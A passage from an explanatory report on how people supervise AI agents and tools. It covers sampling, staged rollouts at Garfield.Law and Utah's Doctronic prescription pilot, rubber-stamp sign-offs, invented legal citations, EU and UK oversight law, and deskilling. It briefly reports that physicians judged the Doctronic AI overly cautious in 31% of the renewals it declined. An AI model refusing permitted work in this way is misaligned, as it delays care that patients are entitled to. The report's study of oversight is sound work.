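A random sample is a poor way to look for a fault the auditor already suspects. Suppose 20 of the 500 contracts have side letters and the agent gets all 20 wrong. A random sample of 50 has an 88% chance of including at least one of them, but a checker who reads only the main contract would miss the error. The auditor would do better to ask the sales department for its side letters, check those contracts, and keep the random sample for faults nobody has thought of.

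### Changing the process after an error

After finding an error, the supervisor has to work out the cause, because the fix depends on it. If the agent never had the side letters, the auditor adds the folder containing them. If it had them but treated them as irrelevant, the auditor changes the instructions. If it misread a clear instruction, the task may be too hard for the current model, and a person should take that part back.

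The auditor then has to find all the results the fault could have affected and have the agent redo them. The auditor should also test the new instruction on contracts whose answers are known, including some the agent had already got right, since an instruction about side letters might lead it to report trial periods where there are none.

A change to the instructions or the model also weakens the earlier evidence. If the auditor checked 250 results and then rewrote the instructions, those checks apply only to the old process. The same is true when a supplier updates the model, even if the audit firm has changed nothing. The FRC suggests that firms control how they deploy updates, monitor patterns of failure, and consider recertifying a tool when an update materially alters its performance. The person supervising a single audit may not know about an update, so someone has to tell them.

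### Checking everything first and a sample later

In a staged release, people check every output of a service at first, while they know little about how the system performs, and move to checking a sample once the results are good enough. This was the plan at a law firm in England and for a medical pilot in Utah.

Garfield.Law helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, licensed the firm on 14 March 2025, according to its *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)*. It announced the licence on 6 May, according to Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm* (2025). Garfield's AI system checks an unpaid invoice, drafts letters to the debtor, such as a "polite chaser" for £2, and can prepare a claim and the papers for trial.

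The regulator set two conditions that limit what can go wrong. The Law Gazette reports that the system must not propose case law, which language models are prone to invent, and must get the client's approval for every step. The client can check the facts, because a plumber knows whether the customer paid. But the plumber probably can't tell whether the letter gets the law right, so someone with legal knowledge has to check that.

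At launch, Garfield's co-founder Philip Young, an experienced litigator, checked all the output himself. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that he planned to move to "risk-based sampling" once he was confident in the results. By April 2026, the firm had not fully made that change. Young told Thomas that a lawyer still checked any document a language model had created before it went out, and that users approved everything. The firm also puts rule-based software in overall control to reduce fabrication by the language model.

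Young said it was "comparatively rare" for a lawyer to change anything, and that the human in the loop might soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". He could be right, since needless corrections can do more harm than missed errors when errors are rare. But rare corrections could also mean that the lawyers miss most of the errors. To find out which is true, Garfield would need to measure how many of the errors its lawyers catch, for example by having a second lawyer check a random sample from scratch.

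Utah's pilot involves more danger because a wrong renewal can injure someone. Since January 2026, an AI service called Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. It cannot start a new medicine or change a dose, and the list excludes controlled substances. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which runs for 12 months from signing:

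| Phase | Renewals | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a physician. The system also refers cases that are complex or fall outside its guidelines.

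Later accounts of the terms differ. Medical Economics (2026) describes the first phase as 250 decisions in each class of drug. The agreement lists at least nine classes, so that version could mean more than 2,000 reviews before release instead of reviews for 250 patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a 10% sample, although the agreement requires a review of every renewal. The state can amend the plan in writing, so the terms may have changed.

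Seven months into the pilot, Fierce Healthcare reported that it was still in phase one. The newest figures are in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), from November. The service received 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Nonalgorithmic describes the three-phase design but reports no move to phase two. The wider programme has grown. In *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, Bruce (2026) names three more companies with pilots: Legion, Nolla and August AI.

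In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. Counting approval by either physician as agreement raises the rate to 97%, the figure Doctronic has used publicly.

The 97% figure overstates agreement. A second physician reviewed a renewal only when the first had doubts, so the second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A second physician might have rejected some of the 91% that the first had no doubts about. The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered.

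This last point matters most for subtle errors. Some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests for safe use. Nonalgorithmic cites four researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, who found no evidence in the public materials that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. If the system lacks those records, a physician with only the same information could not check its decisions against them.

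Among the pilot's renewals that physicians reviewed, 13 raised safety concerns on which both physicians disagreed with the AI. The number of renewals reviewed is not given, so a rate cannot be calculated. The state has started its own review with ten volunteer clinicians. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet.

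Even without these problems, 250 patients would be too few to detect a rare danger. If one renewal in 1,000 were seriously wrong, and each patient had one renewal, reviewers who caught every error would have a 22% chance of finding at least one such case in phase one, and a 71% chance by the end of phase two. Reviewers who caught 35% of errors would have only a 35% chance of finding one across both phases. From phase two onward, a physician may find the error only after the patient has started taking the medicine.

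In March, 11 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the programme, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The state declined. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the state cited, among other reasons, the physicians' role in the current phase. That answer is reasonable as long as a physician authorises every renewal, but it doesn't support moving to phase two.

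Reviewing every case also lets the company learn from the AI's errors, but correcting some kinds of error makes further review necessary. The physicians considered the AI overly cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more. That would spare patients some needless delay, but the system would then be more permissive than the one the physicians had checked. Doctronic would need to review every case again for a while before relying on a sample.

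### How an agent differs from a junior colleague

The NSPE's ethics board compared using AI to giving a problem to an intern. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI, says in *Ethical requirements* that lawyers also tend to think of these tools as junior colleagues who can't yet work unsupervised. The comparison is a good guide to giving instructions and checking results, but a supervisor who relies on it too heavily will be unprepared for some of the ways AI differs from a junior colleague.

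A junior auditor who tests 20 contracts a day needs five weeks for all 500. During that time the supervisor hears questions, sees early results and may learn of the side letters by chance. If an agent finishes in an hour, none of this happens unless the supervisor has arranged for the agent to stop partway. A supervisor who looks in after 15 minutes will find 125 contracts done. But speed also makes mistakes quicker to fix. Asking a junior to redo five weeks of work is a serious decision, while running the agent again takes another hour, plus the time to check the new results.

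If one junior misunderstands side letters, colleagues working on other contracts may still get them right. Copies of one agent with the same instructions are likely to share an error, so adding copies increases output without adding a team's variety of views. Their errors can still differ, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Running the agent twice and comparing the results is an easy way to find doubtful contracts, but two matching answers may both be wrong.

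Juniors hide doubts too, but a supervisor who knows them can often tell. An agent's requests for help give some indication of its doubts. In Anthropic's study, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but Anthropic cautions that Claude may not have stopped at the right moments. Doctronic's system referred cases that physicians considered routine and approved others that two physicians thought unsafe. The supervisor should therefore also check some of the work that the agent expressed no doubt about.

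Correcting a junior also has a lasting effect. A junior who is told once about side letters will probably look for them next year, at this client and at others, and may explain them to the next trainee. An agent may follow a correction for the rest of the session and then start the next audit without it, unless someone adds it to the agent's standing instructions or saved memory. By the next morning, the correction can then reach every audit the firm does, including audits where it is wrong. The supervisor therefore has to decide how widely it should apply, which they rarely have to do when explaining something to one trainee.

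## When a sign-off is not a check

Control points, samples and final reviews depend on a person who can check the work properly and reject it. Some organisations appoint a reviewer without providing the time, sources or authority to do this. The reviewer signs anyway, and the signature looks the same as one given after a careful check.

### How approval becomes a formality

A lawyer has two hours a day to approve AI-written contract summaries. Comparing a summary with the contract and its amendments takes 12 minutes, so the lawyer can check ten a day. That was enough when junior colleagues wrote the summaries, but an AI system can produce far more.

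**share of outputs checked = minutes available / (number of outputs × minutes needed for each)**

| Summaries per day | Minutes available for each | Share the lawyer can check | Wrong summaries signed per five-day week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 100% | 0 |
| 30 | 4 | 33% | 8 |
| 60 | 2 | 17% | 20 |
| 120 | 1 | 8% | 44 |

The figures in the last column are based on 8% of the summaries being wrong and the lawyer finding every error in the ones they check. At 60 summaries a day, a lawyer who signs them all but finds only 35% of the errors in the ones they check catches about 6% of all the errors.

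The lawyer could instead spend two minutes on each of the 60 summaries. That is long enough to notice that two dates conflict, but too short, even for a fully alert expert, to find the amendment that changed the end date.

The gap between the time needed to produce work and the time needed to check it can be much wider. In American Banker, Patrick Hall of George Washington University gives a hypothetical example of an AI agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who needs 11 hours to verify them. In an eight-hour day, the agent would produce 160 sets of documents, which would take 220 people a full day to check. Hall adds that companies have a commercial reason to report the three minutes and omit the hours of checking.

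Reviewers can face obstacles besides lack of time, several of which the consulting firm BCG describes. If the AI system supplies no sources, the reviewer must either research the answer from scratch, which cancels the time saved, or accept it because it seems about right. When the system does supply evidence, it usually includes only what supports its answer. Managers often have to meet efficiency targets that allow too little time for review, so a careful reviewer makes the team look slow. Rejecting an output can also mean tedious paperwork, and some organisations may require staff to accept the output.

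BCG gives no figures on how common these problems are. In the survey of US bank professionals that ranked automation bias first among human risks, misaligned incentives came second, with 27%.

### Drafts that add editing work

The time needed for review also depends on how much of the draft the reviewer has to change. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a Dartmouth study of replies to patients, is less conclusive on this than a test on all 146,000 of its conversations would be. It used 144,000 of them as training data, and its three test sets held 300, 100 and 300 messages.

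The researchers compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written, and used software to estimate what a clinician would have to delete from each draft and add to it. By this measure, the best models would reduce clinicians' edits by 25% to 26% compared with deleting the whole draft and writing a new reply. The researchers did not compare editing a draft with having no draft, and they did not time anyone.

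In an example close to the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model in the test, a clinician wants to send five sentences. The draft has ten, two of which match what the clinician wants to say. The clinician deletes eight sentences and writes three, which makes 11 changes. Scrapping the draft would take 15 changes (ten deletions and five new sentences), so editing it reduces the changes by 27%. But a clinician with no draft would only have to write five sentences. Editing the draft means writing two fewer, so it saves time only if reading ten sentences and deleting eight is quicker than writing those two.

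Real clinicians may edit less than this, because not every difference is a fault. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, edits fell by only 24%, although many clinicians would presumably have sent a colleague's reply unchanged.

Some of the differences were substantive, however. Without extra guidance or training, the smaller models asked about symptoms in 2% of their replies, while clinicians did so in 36%. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman who took medicine for acid reflux and had persistent nausea. The AI draft suggested a change of diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A busy physician could easily send the AI's draft because it is polite and plausible and contains no false statements.

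### People who skip the check

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and KPMG. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reports that 66% rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% make mistakes in their work because of AI.

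The first figure counts people who skip checks, so it doesn't mean that two thirds of AI output goes unchecked. It also doesn't measure how often each person skips a check or how much is at stake when they do. The second figure may be too low, since people who don't check their work won't know about all their mistakes.

Le and Kunz, in *When humans stop thinking*, studied what they call AI complacency, an employee's tendency to intentionally neglect checks. They ran six experiments with 1,370 people, who imagined themselves in jobs such as marketing or customer service and reviewed AI-written work. Participants could find the errors by comparing the work with information they already had. In one experiment, a social media post listed a shop as open around the clock, although the client had supplied its closing times.

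Participants who scored higher on complacency were more likely to accept wrong work. In an experiment with 160 retail employees, each extra point on the complacency scale raised the odds of accepting a false summary of customer feedback by about 70%. Years of retail experience made no measurable difference to complacency. In the social media experiment, complacency predicted acceptance of the two wrong posts but not of the two correct ones, which suggests complacent participants were not just approving more of everything.

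Le and Kunz treat accepting wrong work without thorough verification as a sign that someone deliberately skipped the check. But a participant who looked and missed the error would also accept the work, so the experiments can't show how much of the neglect was intentional.

### Citations that nobody looked up

An invented court case is one of the easiest AI errors to catch, because anyone can search for the case and fail to find it. If one reaches a judge, probably nobody searched for it.

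Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. The total was 2,334 on 23 November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), up from 712 the previous December, according to *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025).

New cases seem to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools. If he is right, people may be checking no more than before and just receiving drafts with fewer invented cases. Part of the fall may also disappear as he finds more decisions. Besides the 1,390 cases from 2026, the database now holds 944 from earlier years, over 200 more than it held in total last December.

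Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, counted 587 US entries involving lawyers in October, 116 of which recorded a professional sanction. The true number of invented citations must be higher, because Charlotin tracks only those a court has dealt with.

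Many invented citations get past the checks in academic publishing. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were invented. Journals and preprint moderators caught only a fraction of them.

The Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) deals with a UK solicitor who failed to supervise an immigration claim. His name appeared beside the statement of truth on the claim form, but the legal arguments attached to the form cited four cases with false references. The solicitor's brother, whom he described as a very junior caseworker, wrote the arguments. The solicitor accepted that some of the citations came from AI.

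The solicitor had not checked the arguments. Another employee, whom he could not identify, had completed the form and signed it in his name. He told the tribunal that his staff had no means of using AI, although anyone with access to Google can use it. The firm's records were so poor that he didn't know how many other cases his brother had worked on, so nobody could be sure of finding the same errors in those cases.

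The tribunal called the case "principally about supervision". It did not matter whether a trainee or ChatGPT had inserted the errors, because the qualified lawyer had to ensure that someone checked the document. The tribunal thought that a supervisor who lets a junior's false citations through is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who misses their own, because the supervisor also fails to help the junior develop. It referred the solicitor to his regulator.

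The tribunal's claim form now requires lawyers to confirm that every authority exists, that a reader can find it under the citation given, and that it supports the point it is cited for. A quick search is enough to confirm the first two, but the lawyer has to read the case to confirm the third.

### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In 2025, Deloitte repaid part of its fee to the Australian government over similar errors. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had commissioned a report, for about A$440,000, on the system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After the department published it, Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book he had never heard of, attributed to a colleague. The book did not exist. The report also cited nonexistent academic papers and included an invented quotation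 from a court judgment.

In October, the department published a corrected version that disclosed Deloitte's use of a language model. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed. If so, the recommendations never depended on the invented sources, and readers may reasonably wonder which of the remaining sources they depend on.

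Both Deloitte and the department had accepted the report before Rudge read it. He was suspicious because he knew his colleague's work, but someone without that knowledge could have looked for the book in a library catalogue. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI* (Hale, 2026) describes a similar failure at another large firm.

### What the law counts as human involvement

Professional rules determine who is responsible for signed work. Under data protection law, it also matters whether a person really took the decision. With some exceptions, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 made it harder for organisations to avoid this rule by having an employee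 approve every decision.

A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The EU court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost every case. The EU court reasoned that people would otherwise lose protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not have to.

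BCG calls this a textbook case of automation bias, but the court examined how far the score determined the outcome, not how bank staff weighed the evidence. It set no percentage at which a lender begins to draw strongly on a score. The rate of agreement alone can't establish whether a lender does so, since a careful employee will usually agree with a good score. Cases where the employee had other evidence against the score would be more informative, because they would show whether that evidence ever changed the decision.

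Guidelines from EU data protection authorities require the person reviewing a decision to have the authority and competence to change it, and to consider all the relevant data. An employee who sees only a score and an "approve" button would not meet this requirement, however conscientious they were.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. "Oversight" here covers both review and supervision, since the people in charge must be able to interpret and override the output, and to monitor and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

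Knowing about automation bias may not help much, because training and instructions did not prevent it in the studies Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed. Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not set a minimum time for a decision or a minimum share of errors that the person must catch. It also covers only high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, recruitment and marking students' work, so it does not apply to most contract summaries and audit memos.

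Article 14 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying it until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Anyone relying on the article therefore needs to check which date applies to their system.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling (using software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics). The Act doesn't otherwise define "meaningful", but ministers can add detail through regulations.

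A decision that fails the UK test is usually still lawful, because the Act allows more automated decisions than EU law does, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, contest the outcome and ask for a human to intervene. If an employee approves decisions without really considering them, the organisation may owe people safeguards that it has not provided.

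### Whether requiring a human helps

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In a 2022 article, he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms and found that research suggests people can't do this reliably. The requirement then makes a flawed algorithm look safe. An agency can adopt a tool it could not otherwise justify, because a person will supposedly catch the mistakes.

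In the FRC's example of board minutes, the audit firm accepted more errors from its summarising tool in testing because an auditor would also read the minutes. That is sensible if the auditor does read them. If the auditor is too busy and signs off without reading them, the firm has lowered its standard for the tool without getting the check that justified doing so.

Green wants agencies to provide evidence that an algorithm is suitable and that the planned oversight works, then seek public approval. He doesn't propose removing human reviewers. His objection is stronger when an organisation can use a tool only because it promises review, since a mediocre reviewer may then leave people worse off than if there were no tool. If the organisation would have used the tool anyway, even a mediocre reviewer removes some errors.

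In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the person closest to a complex automated system, such as a reviewer, can take the blame when it fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the person can absorb blame in a way that protects the system. One of her examples is the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. The operators took much of the blame, even though an indicator light had misled them into thinking that a stuck valve had closed.

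The lawyer with two minutes per summary is in a similar position. The firm decides how many summaries the lawyer must review, but the lawyer's name is on any summary that turns out to be wrong. Elish's argument applies much less well to a lawyer who submits an invented case, because that lawyer could easily have looked up the citation.

Courts have differed on who should take the blame. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but still misdescribed the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained over 200 staff. The court made him pay $2,500 himself and did not penalise the firm.

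An English judge did the opposite, calling two invented citations "in substance a failure of management" and deciding not to refer the individual solicitor to the regulator, according to Legal Futures' *Judge blames law firm not solicitor for fake AI cases*. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers had broken conduct rules but fined only two. The third had received the filing at the last minute and still took responsibility for its errors. Both judges considered what the person could realistically have done, as Elish's argument requires.

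The main reply to Green and Elish is that people check more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. Kunz and Le conclude that lack of accountability is the main cause of AI complacency. In their social media experiment, some participants had to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. Others were responsible only for basic verification, and their work could go straight to the client. Participants who felt less accountable were more complacent. In a later experiment, this link was strongest when the task was complex and participants were busy.

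This evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. In the first three experiments, feeling less accountable had no significant effect on accepting wrong work except through complacency, which the researchers measured but did not control. The instructions also gave one group less checking to do, so some participants in that group may just have been following instructions.

An older experiment supports the reply more directly. In 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that people in a simulated flight task showed less automation bias if they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Le and Kunz likewise found that complacency did less harm when participants were accountable for the outcome than for following the right steps, which an employee can do without noticing that the answer is wrong.

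Having to sign a review may not make the reviewer more thorough. The medical journal reviewers who had to sign their reports found no more weaknesses than those who didn't, perhaps because nobody was going to ask them what they had missed. Even the threat of serious consequences doesn't always make people check their work. ComplexDiscovery's *A lawyer fed AI citations to his own regulator* describes a solicitor who submitted false citations while his regulator was already prosecuting him. The tribunal gave great weight to the fact that he did it repeatedly, and struck him off.

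Making reviewers responsible also doesn't give them more time. The lawyer with 60 summaries and two hours may take more care after learning that a regulator could ask about any of them, but still can't check more than ten. Taking the responsibility seriously means refusing to sign the other 50, which the lawyer can do only if the firm allows it.

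## How the human keeps the skill to judge the work

Even with enough time to check AI-written summaries and the authority to reject them, a lawyer has to be able to tell a good summary from a bad one. Senior lawyers learned to do this partly by writing summaries themselves. If an AI system now writes all the summaries, those lawyers get less practice, and trainees may never get any.

### What automation leaves to people

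*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in automated industrial plants. Engineers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to a human operator, who watches the system and takes over when it fails. Failures tend to need unusual responses, so the operator needs more skill than average but no longer does the routine work that maintained it.

Bainbridge wrote that an operator's knowledge suffers because people find it harder to recall what they rarely use. They also build this kind of knowledge only by using it and finding out whether it worked, so classroom teaching without practice achieves little. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on former manual operators, who had skills that later generations would not have.

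A reviewer of AI drafts mainly needs current knowledge of the subject. Someone who stopped drafting years ago can keep up with new laws or accounting standards by reading, and checking drafts gives some practice. But reviewers often get no feedback on the errors they miss, as in Biro's experiment, so they can't learn from those errors.

A supervisor also needs practical knowledge of the work, such as where a sales department keeps its side letters. Little of this is in textbooks or finished drafts. An auditor who hasn't tested a contract for ten years might still recognise a wrong conclusion about revenue but no longer think to ask for the side letters.

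The operators Bainbridge described sometimes had only minutes or seconds to react, but a reviewer of professional work can usually look up a forgotten rule. Forgetting the details of a rule is therefore less serious for the reviewer than forgetting that the rule exists.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done over 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and from then on they used it on some days but not others.

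In the three months before the AI system arrived, doctors in the study found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of colonoscopies done without AI and 25.3% of those done with it.

Detection fell, and chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But a before-and-after comparison like this can't show that the AI system caused the fall, because it included no group of doctors who worked through the same months without ever using the system.

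Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

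The 25.3% rate with AI is also lower than expected. In an earlier trial, the same system raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken the original 28.4% to about 34%. Instead, the rate fell. The doctors may have become worse even with AI's help, or there may have been fewer adenomas to find. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could also be due to chance, so it doesn't establish either explanation.

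If the AI system did cause the fall in detection, the doctors probably lost attention more than knowledge, since they had an average of nearly 28 years' experience and were unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused.

Two other studies found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. This study counted colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, whereas the Polish study counted adenomas of any size, so only the changes within each row are comparable.

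| Doctors | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors improved with AI but, after adjustment for differences between patients, kept almost none of the gain. The experienced doctors barely changed, but there were only six of them, and the data are consistent with a true fall from 28% to about 23%.

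In Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covered three years at a hospital with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, and it improved among doctors who were already good at it. The Polish result is a reason to keep measuring detection without AI, but the three studies together don't establish that AI generally makes experienced doctors worse.

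### Learning a new skill with AI

The Polish doctors already had the skill, but Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how AI affects people who are still learning one. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who knew the programming language Python but not Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The engineers had 35 minutes to write two small features with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

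According to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, the engineers with AI scored 50% on average and those without it scored 67%. The largest gap was on questions about debugging (finding out why code fails). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Twelve of them relied on it to write or debug the code, and they averaged about 33%. Another 12 asked it for explanations, or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so the second 12 may just have been more interested or more able.

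The engineers without AI made more mistakes, and Anthropic suspects that fixing those mistakes taught them debugging. Encountering errors was not enough to teach it. *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, a critical review of the study by jenniferplusplus, points out that the participants who kept asking the assistant to fix their errors spent the longest on the task and had the lowest scores.

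The same review argues that the comparison was unfair because the group without AI also lacked ordinary aids such as automatic code completion. That is a good reason not to blame AI in particular. But lacking those aids would hardly raise quiz scores unless working without them helped people learn, in which case the lesson for training is much the same. The review also objects that a quiz straight after the task doesn't measure what people remember a month later, and this objection is harder to answer.

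*How does AI impact skill formation?*, by the software engineer Goedecke, accepts that people learn less from a task they hand to AI, but argues that they may learn as much overall by doing more tasks. If they learn three quarters as much from each task, they need to do a third more tasks. The AI group's quiz scores were about three quarters of the other group's, but the AI group finished only about 8% sooner. The assistant used GPT-4o, already an old model, and a current agent would probably save far more time. Goedecke doubts, though, that many quick tasks teach the same things as fewer slow ones.

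### The paradox of supervision

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them about working with Claude. Its report describes a "paradox of supervision": using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that heavy use may wear away.

One engineer explained that someone who tracks down a difficult bug by hand reads a lot of code and documentation unrelated to the bug, and so learns how the whole system works. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer could learn less about the rest of the system. Another engineer said they mostly used AI when they already knew what the answer should look like, an ability they had developed by programming "the hard way".

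These are the impressions of people who build the tool, and Anthropic did not test their skills. In a later survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), engineers reported that with AI they use a debugger less and don't break large problems into parts before writing code as often. Supervisors also need to break work into parts, so losing that habit may make engineers worse at supervising.

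Such a loss can stay hidden for years. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied an IT services firm that stopped using software for fixed-asset accounting, which tracks things like buildings and equipment. The accountants had used the software for more than a decade and no longer knew how to do several routine tasks without it, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026). The software was not AI, and this is only one firm. But *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), by the same group, warns that neither workers nor managers may notice that skills are fading. A reviewer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that they can still do the work.

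### How juniors learn to judge

A trainee who summarises 40 contracts by hand will find amendments in odd places, get a few dates wrong and be corrected by a senior colleague. After some years of this, the trainee can check other people's summaries. If an AI system does the summarising, trainees don't develop this skill, but the firm won't notice the loss until the seniors who can still check the results retire. A firm may also be reluctant to pay for slow, manual training when the trainee could take the skill to a competitor.

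Rinta-Kahila told Scientific American that the next generation of programmers may not understand the foundations of coding well without hands-on experience, and that the same applies to accounting and law. This is a forecast, but it resembles what Bainbridge said about plant operators.

AI can also teach juniors. A senior engineer at Anthropic regretted getting fewer questions from junior colleagues, but thought they got better answers from Claude and learned faster. Senior engineers also learn from a junior's questions what the junior has misunderstood. When those questions go to Claude instead, someone who supervises both the junior and the AI system has to find this out in another way.

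Checking AI drafts might replace some of the practice that juniors used to get from writing drafts themselves. The less experienced Norwegian doctors became neither clearly better nor clearly worse after a period of using AI. This is mildly reassuring about harm to their skills, but disappointing as training. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the juniors who did well were those who worked out or asked why the code was right. A firm could ask trainees to explain an AI draft to a senior colleague before they approve it, which would at least show whether they understood it.

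Senior staff may need training too. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) found that skill at developing software with AI is separate from general engineering experience, and that seniority does not reliably predict it. It recommends that companies teach people how to verify AI output instead of expecting them to pick it up on the job.

### Practising without AI

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, but it can present rare events that the trainer knows about and the trainee doesn't. Similarly, some of Anthropic's engineers occasionally solve a problem without Claude, even when they know it could do the job. A lawyer could summarise one contract a week without AI.

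It is unclear how well this works. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

In the Polish study, doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after the system arrived. If AI did reduce their skill, this much regular practice without it was not enough to prevent the loss. In the Japanese hospital, about half of the procedures also took place without AI, but detection did not fall, so the amount of practice alone can't explain the difference. What doctors learned about their results might matter more, as Bainbridge's point about feedback would suggest, but neither study tested this.

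Working without AI can also test whether people still have a skill. Sánchez proposes that hospitals try out regular audits of how well clinicians perform unaided. An audit could reveal that a skill has been lost before someone has to rely on it, though it doesn't restore the skill.

### Which skills can lapse

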